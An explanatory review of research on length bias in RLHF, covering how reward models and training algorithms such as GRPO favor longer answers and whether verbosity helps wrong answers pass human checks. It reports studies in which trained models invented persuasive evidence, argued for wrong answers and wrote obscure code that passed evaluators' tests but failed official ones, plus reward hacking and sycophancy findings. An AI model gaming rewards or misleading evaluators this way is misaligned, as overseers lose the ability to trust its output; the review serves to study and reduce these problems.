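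In a follow-up, the researchers gave five models only the page that contained the error, with the same instructions. They used 36 cases, leaving out mathematical proofs, which often depend on definitions given elsewhere, and errors that spanned several sections. The table compares results for the whole paper with results for the single page. Recall is the share of known errors that the model found, and precision is the share of its reports that matched a known error.

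| Model | Change in recall (points) | Change in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 | +4.7 |
| o3 | +8.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning) | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The two strongest models found the same errors more easily when there was less text around them. The weaker models gained little or nothing, and Son and colleagues conclude that Qwen's difficulty was recognizing errors at all. A gain of thirteen points on 36 cases is only about five errors, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. A single page also gives a model fewer places to look and fewer chances to report something else, so a lucky match is more likely. The rest of a scientific paper is also dense material that the model has to understand, unlike the padding in a wordy chatbot answer.

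The results on whole papers also allow a rough test of the assumption that checking is random. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt, and it found 37.8% in at least one of four attempts. Four attempts would have found only 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors each time, and about 56% if each attempt had had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that chance affected which errors o3 found but that some errors were consistently harder to find than others. Another model, o4-mini, found more errors when the researchers let it reason for longer.

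In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,236 step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Human annotators had marked the sections that contained errors. Models that read a whole solution before listing its faulty sections did markedly worse on solutions of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. Models that scored the sections one after another were less accurate overall, but their accuracy varied less with length. This suggests that dividing a long text into parts can reduce the effect of length on a checker's accuracy. But the researchers did not lengthen any solutions for the test, and harder problems tend to produce longer solutions, so some of the decline may be due to difficulty.

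The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable, so the studies' absolute scores are out of date. A newer result, from *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), is less clear. A judge model had to separate hallucinated outputs from well-founded ones. Its AUC was 0.89 for the shortest quarter of outputs, 0.97 for the third quarter and 0.90 for the longest. For the longest tenth it was 0.80, but that group had only 31 outputs and a margin of error of about 0.11. The group began at 292 characters, or around 50 words, so even these outputs were not long. A second detector in the same study also did worst on the longest tenth, though its mistakes were less closely related to length than the judge's.

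### The missing experiment

There is reasonably strong evidence that longer explanations raise people's confidence without making them better judges, at least for non-experts and short texts. It is plausible that people also catch a smaller share of the errors in longer answers, but the evidence is weak. Studies of models support this second claim somewhat better than studies of people do. Comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF cannot settle the question, even where the false positive rate rises, because training changes the tone and structure of answers as well as their length.

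To test directly whether readers miss more errors in longer answers, researchers could take a 100-word answer with one false sentence and pad it to 200, 400 and 800 words with true, fluent sentences that add nothing the reader needs. The false sentence would keep its wording, and its position would vary at random between the beginning, middle and end. Each reader would see only one version of each answer. Matching texts without the error would show whether readers of longer answers were worse at spotting mistakes or just more willing to accept everything. Readers would also have to point to the error, since they could reject an answer for the wrong reason.

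Half the readers should work under a time limit and half without one. If limited checking is the cause, detection should fall with length under the time limit and fall much less without it. If the cause is that longer texts make a better impression, detection should fall in both groups, and readers should also accept more of the correct texts as they get longer. Adding texts lengthened with useful detail instead of padding would show whether additional reasoning helps readers find the mistake.

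Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of errors found, researchers would need nearly 400 judgments at each length, and more if many people judge each text. Friedman and colleagues' participants made 168 judgments of wrong responses across all three lengths combined.

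## How reward models learn to favor length and training amplifies it

A preference for longer answers can shape a model even if readers catch every error, because training will tend to favor length if the score tends to rise with it. Raters usually prefer longer answers only slightly, but a reward model fitted to their choices can depend on length much more heavily, and training a policy on that reward model can amplify the preference further.

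Singhal and colleagues traced this sequence in 2023, in the founding study of length bias in RLHF. They built their reward models and policies from Llama-7B, which is small and old by current standards, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They used three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, human raters chose between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange forums decided which of two technical answers was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with prompts that steered one to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

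| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

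### From a slight skew to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues calculated the correlations by sampling eight answers to each prompt, correlating reward with length among those eight, and averaging over prompts. Questions that need longer answers therefore cannot explain the result. A correlation of 0.72 means length alone could account for about half of the variation in reward between answers to the same question.

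A 55.7% skew toward longer answers can produce such a strong correlation between reward and length because the correlation depends on what else the reward model has learned. A model that only counted words would match the choices of WebGPT's raters just 55.7% of the time, yet its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The reward model trained on WebGPT had apparently learned little else, since it matched the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate in these settings, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main problem.

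Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' scores over several passes through the training data. For each pair, they recorded the margin between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero, which means that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When the margin was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher score, whether or not that was the preferred answer. A fairly small set of easy examples may therefore have taught it to rely on length.

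Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: a reward model has to compress many qualities into one number, and this compression best preserves easily detected traits such as length. They also cite evidence that process reward models, which grade a solution step by step, gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was unchanged.

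### How much of the reward gain came from length

RLHF raised the average reward in all three settings, but it also made the answers longer. To separate the two changes, Singhal and colleagues introduced the non-length reward gain, or NRG. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that they could compare answers of similar length:

NRG = Σ (share of all answers in the bucket) × (average reward after training − average reward before training, within the bucket)

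The sum runs over all buckets, and the shares count answers from both models together. Dividing NRG by the total gain in reward gives the fraction of the gain that did not come from moving to longer answers.

Suppose there are just two length buckets. Before training, a model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average reward of 1, so its overall average is 0.2. After training, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, raising the overall average to 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.1, so NRG is 0.1, or 14% of the gain. The rest came from writing more long answers.

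On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the NRG was 0.02. One prompt asked why adults don't roll out of bed. Before RLHF, the model answered in one sentence that attributed this to muscle memory. After RLHF, it gave a similar explanation and added six sentences about discomfort, safety, personal choice and medication, among other things.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets held answers from both models to compare. When Singhal and colleagues retrained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, many answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had less room to gain reward by writing more. That may partly explain why Stack's share was so much higher.

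NRG also measures the learned reward, which can differ from quality. If a longer answer earns more reward because it contains more useful information, NRG still attributes that gain to length.

### A reward for length alone

If the learned reward mostly encouraged length, a reward that measured nothing else should produce similar results. Singhal and colleagues tried this with

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

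where L is a target length. The reward is 1 when an answer has exactly L tokens and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They then used language models as simulated raters to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
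| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in every setting. The simulated raters may themselves favor length, so this could mean only that both methods exploited that preference. But the last row suggests that the preference doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy won more often than the longest of eight answers did, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens and the longest of eight averaged 141.

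Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty accounts for this. The starting model would rarely write repetitive padding, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment therefore shows that the policies gained little from the learned reward that they did not also gain from a crude length target, at least as far as these judges could tell, but it does not show that RLHF's improvements were empty.

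### Why balancing the data did not solve the problem

One remedy is to remove the skew from the preference data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one in each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
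| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

A reward model that can't use length inevitably loses some accuracy, because length helps predict which answer people chose, whether or not they were right to care about it. Balancing also discards data. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than chance, which suggests that the original had learned almost nothing it could use without length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues later found that balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response.

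The correlation that remained on RLCD is harder to explain. Singhal and colleagues take it as a sign that easy features such as length can dominate a reward model even when the data is balanced. Another possibility is that the model was responding to something that accompanies length. Balancing the data makes the longer answer no more likely to be preferred, but a reward model can still learn to give higher scores for examples or explanations, which tend to make answers longer. The correlation would then stay high even if length itself had no effect on the score.

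Other changes to the data also had mixed results. Training only on pairs that were hard for the reward model left the correlation on WebGPT at 0.67 and lowered accuracy. Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 in all three settings without reducing accuracy. The weaker correlation did not lead to shorter answers on RLCD, where the policy trained on that reward model averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 for the policy trained on the standard one.

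Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, down from 203 before RLHF, and the simulated raters preferred its answers to those of standard RLHF 57% of the time. This may be because reward models can learn more from technical questions once length no longer predicts preference.

### How training amplifies a small preference

At the optimum of RLHF, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that in practice, the change in probability depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how the score varies across the answers the model might write.

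A policy chooses among answers of many lengths, so it also matters how much those lengths vary. Suppose that a model's answers average 100 tokens and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. The reward model adds 0.3 for every 100 extra tokens, and nothing else that it rewards is related to length. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its center without changing its width, so the average length rises by

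slope × variance / β = 0.003 × 40² / 0.1 = 48 tokens

The average answer would grow from 100 tokens to 148. Halving the penalty to 0.05 would raise it to 196. But if the standard deviation were only 10 tokens, the increase at the original penalty would be 3 tokens, because the starting model would almost never write a long answer for training to reinforce.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of amplification in real training, using the same sort of Reddit summaries as Stiennon and colleagues. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. After RLHF, the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before, and far longer than either group in the data. The policy also copied much more of the original posts, although raters had shown only a slight preference for copying.

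In a second task, which trained a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists, so raters showed no visible preference for them. After RLHF, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained lists. Training can evidently amplify a feature that raters' choices do not seem to favor, perhaps because the reward model has linked it with something they do favor.

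Eisenstein and colleagues hoped that combining several reward models would prevent this. They trained five, each built on a language model pretrained from a different random starting point, and averaged their scores. This ensemble produced better answers overall, but the answers still grew longer and used more lists because all five models rewarded these features. Combining models helps when their mistakes differ, but here the policy had moved toward texts unlike anything in the preference data, and the reward models all seem to have extrapolated from that data in the same wrong direction.

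Training can make a policy's answers longer even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the preference data itself. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Other rewards leave length unchanged or reduce it. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness and found that its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Training with this reward model did not make answers longer. Short replies, such as refusals, are often the safest. Omitting a figure is an easy way to avoid getting it wrong, and when Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their sources, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers.

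*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows a policy shortening or lengthening its answers depending on which the reward favored. The reward came from a critic, a model that estimates how well an answer will do, and this critic tended to favor short answers. The researchers subtracted a correction for length at four strengths, from none to full. Answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% as the correction grew stronger. Under the full correction, the policy exploited a bonus for long answers instead of short ones. A correction that removes the average length trend in existing answers can still leave a length bonus that the policy can exploit by writing different answers.

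### Reward models after attempts to fix the bias

Developers have since tried to train reward models that do not favor length, and some of these now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models. One was older and built on DeBERTa, a small text-analysis network. The other four were newer, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and their developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity.

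The test used grade-school math problems, which have definite answers that can be explained briefly or at length. For each problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. They then had it rewrite the correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised the average to 477 words. The test measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, using first the concise version and then the verbose one. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases.

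The table gives the share of problems on which it did, before and after a correction that removes length information from inside the reward model.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
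| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. It looked accurate on the verbose solutions only because the correct one was always much longer. All four newer models did better on the concise solutions and lost 7 to 25 points when the correct solution was verbose. The Allen Institute's model ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one almost 44% of the time. This is overcorrection, because a model may reasonably mark down a bloated solution to a simple problem, but not so far that a wrong solution ranks higher.

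Part of the penalty might be justified, because the verbose versions may contain confused or mistaken steps. The model that wrote them had only 8 billion parameters and was told to make them two to three times as long. But such errors probably don't explain the whole penalty, since the correction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models without changing the solutions.

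The correction works on the reward model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads a text.

1. Feed the reward model many pairs of concise and verbose correct solutions, and record the activations from which it calculates each score.
2. Subtract the average activation for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity.
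3. For every new answer, remove the part of its activation h that lies along that direction, then calculate the score as usual:

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

This can work only if the model represents length mainly along one direction. To check, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish long from concise solutions using the activations. For the four newer models, its AUC was nearly 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Removing a single direction lowered the AUC to 0.51 for the Allen Institute's model but only to 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model, which must store some information about length in other directions.

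Removing the bias lowered the older model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 84% to 47%, roughly its score on concise ones, but did not give it any new ability. Skywork-Llama-8B showed only a small change, which was not statistically significant.

The correction did little harm elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new math problems. The average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the older model. In the newer ones, reward was almost unrelated to length among solutions to the same problem, so there was little bias to remove. They did not train any policies on the corrected reward models, so their study does not show whether a policy would still learn to produce long or short answers in some other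 way.

Their results also show that a raw correlation between reward and length can mislead, because pooling answers to different prompts mixes the effect of length with differences between the prompts. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. By that measure the newer models still favor length, although they penalized it in the math test. Among answers to the same everyday instruction, the correlation was only 0.17 for the older model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer ones. Singhal and colleagues measured 0.55 to 0.72 in a similar way in 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the best open reward models depend on length much less than they used to.

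### Long answers caused by the training algorithm

A policy can also learn to write more even when no judge has a preference about length, because of how some reinforcement learning algorithms average over tokens. This effect matters most in training on math and programming problems, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the extra text on these problems is the model's working, which the user may not see.

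The best-known case is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the policy writes a group of G answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward R with the group's average to get its advantage:

A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Leaving out a clipping rule that limits the size of each update, GRPO adjusts the policy to increase

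J = (1/G) × Σ over answers [ (1/length of the answer) × Σ over its tokens (A × r) ]

where r is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. The important term is 1/length, which spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens.

Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones, so that each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400. Each token of the short one gets a weight of −1/100, or −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −1/400, or −0.0025. The answers are equally wrong, but GRPO penalizes each token of the long one only a quarter as much. Over many updates, the policy's wrong answers should therefore tend to get longer.

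For right answers the effect is reversed. If the two right answers also had 100 and 400 tokens, GRPO would encourage each token of the short one four times as strongly, which favors shorter answers. The overall effect depends on how often the policy fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard questions produce more wrong answers and so push the policy toward longer answers until it can solve most of those questions.

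Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. In the example, each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.5, and with a constant of 1,000, every token in both answers has a weight of −0.0005. Another algorithm, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which also gives tokens in long and short answers equal weight (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026).

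Liu and colleagues trained a small model on math problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the model solved more problems, so some of the growth may have been useful reasoning. Answers kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but their length leveled off under Dr. GRPO, which also led to substantially shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's averaging may account for part of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which many researchers had read as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length.

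*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler training methods, one that learned only from correct answers and one that also learned from incorrect ones. The method that also used incorrect answers produced longer outputs, as the explanation predicts, since only wrong answers are penalized less when they are longer.

The effect may be small in many cases. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at about 212 tokens and lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295, though the sample was only 100 problems. Incorrect answers were already much longer before training, so a length gap between right and wrong answers is not enough to show this bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the pushes from right and wrong answers usually nearly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that accepts or rejects each answer's update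 as a whole.

Implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that most early RLHF used, can average in the same way as GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected five popular open-source implementations, and all five divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's published formula does not. One of them was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the averaging might have contributed to the growth in length that they attributed to reward models. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, because in the same project the harmlessness reward did not lengthen answers and the balanced reward for Stack shortened them.

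When training uses both a learned reward and GRPO, it is harder to tell why answers get longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the average answer from Qwen3-8B doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting a length-biased reward, which is plausible, but GRPO's averaging of the loss over each response's tokens could have added to the increase. Training the same model on the same reward with Dr. GRPO would show how much.

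## Whether training rewards verbosity that hides mistakes

Training that makes answers longer may also make readers less likely to notice mistakes in them, even without any intent to deceive. If readers accept long wrong answers more often than short wrong ones, and training rewards acceptance, the model will tend to write longer wrong answers.

### The selection argument

Suppose readers accept 80% of correct answers, 50% of long wrong ones and 40% of short wrong ones, and a reward model scores each answer by its chance of acceptance. The table shows the results of the earlier formula for the optimum of RLHF, with its factor of e^(score/β), when β = 0.1. It covers a question that the starting model gets right half the time and one that it never gets right.

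| Kind of answer | Readers accept | Right half the time, before | After | Never right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Long and wrong | 50% | 25% | 2% | 50% | 73% |
| Short and wrong | 40% | 25% | 1% | 50% | 27% |

On the first question, training nearly eliminates wrong answers because correct ones get much more reward. On the second, the policy can increase its reward only by making its wrong answers longer. For both questions, the share of wrong answers that readers accept (the false positive rate) rises from 45% to 47%. No amount of training could raise it above 50%, the rate for long wrong answers. A large increase therefore requires readers to accept some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others.

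Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this argument. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem covers any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't:

change in the behavior's share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behavior. The average of e^(score/β) is m₁ among those answers, m₀ among the rest and Z among all answers. For long wrong answers to the second question, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.23, which is the rise from 50% to 73%.

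The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the behavior, which limits how much training can change the behavior's frequency. The exponential gives the highest scores the most weight. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a few answers with very high scores can therefore make training favor a behavior that scores badly on average.

For training to reward verbosity that hides mistakes, four things have to be true:

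1. Readers accept long wrong answers more often than short wrong ones, because of their length.
2. The reward model reproduces that difference.
3. The starting model writes both kinds of wrong answer, and cannot easily earn more by being right.
4. After training, wrong answers are longer, and readers accept more of them for that reason.

The first claim could be true even if errors are no harder to see in long answers, because the greater leniency that the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest would be enough. There is good evidence for the second claim in older reward models but much less in recent ones. Testing the fourth claim requires people to judge a model's answers from before and after training.

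### An experiment with human evaluators

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. In programming, it wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem, and the code counted as correct if it passed all the official tests (34 on average).

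They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

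The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct judgments. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which model produced an output. Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted confidence above 50% as approval.

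| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained one got wrong, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The rise in their error rates was statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), where there were ten evaluators.

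Carelessness by the evaluators does not explain the result either. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, and the tests were more varied.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was persuasive. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model was also better at picking out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its error. The trained model argued more consistently,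 and its fallacies were subtler.

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, yet evaluators could easily find its error because the code was clearly organized.

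Wen and colleagues neither varied output length nor adjusted for it, so it is unclear from their results how much of the increase, if any, came from longer answers. Longer arguments would have left evaluators less time per claim, but the evaluators had little time for checking in any case. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as they had.

If length alone explained the increase, people would have to accept long wrong arguments at least 24 points more often than they accepted the average wrong argument before training. That would be a large effect, so the changes in evidence and consistency more likely explain most of the increase.

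### When the model cannot be right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) critiqued the experiment in detail in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the question-answering training with the Arena reward and at first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

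The code turned out to cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length before the policy received them. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward rose too. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the model or prompt also contributed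 to the original pattern.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work without seeing everything. This is a reasonable defense of limiting what the reward model saw, since evaluators with three minutes could not read the passage either, but a weaker one for hiding most of the passage from the policy. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

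The critique does not overturn the human results, but it changes how to interpret them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained the model in only one of the three settings. In the original experiment, the policy was mostly in the position of the second question in the table above, where it could get more reward only by being more convincing. A model that can find the right answer does better by giving it, and in the repaired experiment the model did so. Even there, 28% of its answers were wrong after training, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those.

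In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the original rewards. This policy's arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure. If the question-answering runs used the same shortened passages, the policy still had some room to become more accurate, perhaps by using clues in the answer options. The original results would then be due partly to the reward model and partly to the missing text.

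The programming experiment has milder problems. Its code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder to read even if the reward did not favor obscurity. They did not retrain the programming model, so this is a conjecture.

They also do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. They question how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators supply the feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence that the effect occurs. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, and reports that RLHF made models considerably more prone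 to it.

### Whether longer answers contain more errors

A long answer could also be less reliable because it contains more mistakes, whether or not its length helps to hide them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length. An automated checker split each biography into single facts and looked for support for each one in Wikipedia, then in Google results if necessary. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts.

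In biographies, the share of supported facts was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many true statements as a 100-word one and nearly nine times as many false ones. The additional 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5%, almost double the 5.5% in the short version.

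Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** They changed the first sentence of each biography to make it false, for example by altering a date of birth, and had the model continue. The accuracy of the following sentence fell by only half a point, and the rest of the biography was no less accurate than before.
- **The model loses track as the text grows.** They asked for a section on the person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Accuracy in the career section hardly changed when the earlier section grew from 100 words to about 400.
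- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

The results favor the third explanation. They also count against the earlier suggestion that hallucinated answers run long because the model builds on an early mistake. After a false opening, the biographies contained slightly fewer facts than before.

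This is good evidence that asking a model for more text can lower its accuracy, though it comes from a single model that newer ones have since surpassed. Earlier findings were mixed, and Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. The effect should also depend on the subject. A model can write 500 words about a famous person it knows well before it has to guess, but it may start guessing after two sentences about an obscure one. Training that pushes every answer toward the same greater length would therefore reduce accuracy the most on obscure subjects.

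### Whether models write more when they are unsure

The request set the length of the biographies, but models also write more than they were asked to. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model is told to be concise but gives a response that could be shortened without losing meaning. They compare this to the way people hesitate and ramble when they don't know an answer.

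They gave 14 models questions from five datasets, keeping only questions whose correct answer was about three words or fewer, and asked for a single phrase if possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 15% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these repeated the question or added unrequested detail. Others were vague, or listed several candidates so that one might be right. One model, when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

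Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. Recall favors verbose responses, which have more chances to include the right words. It still averaged 12 points lower for verbose responses than for concise ones, and it was lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. But verbose responses scored 9 points higher than concise ones for Claude 3 Haiku on one dataset and for Gemini 1.5 Flash on another.

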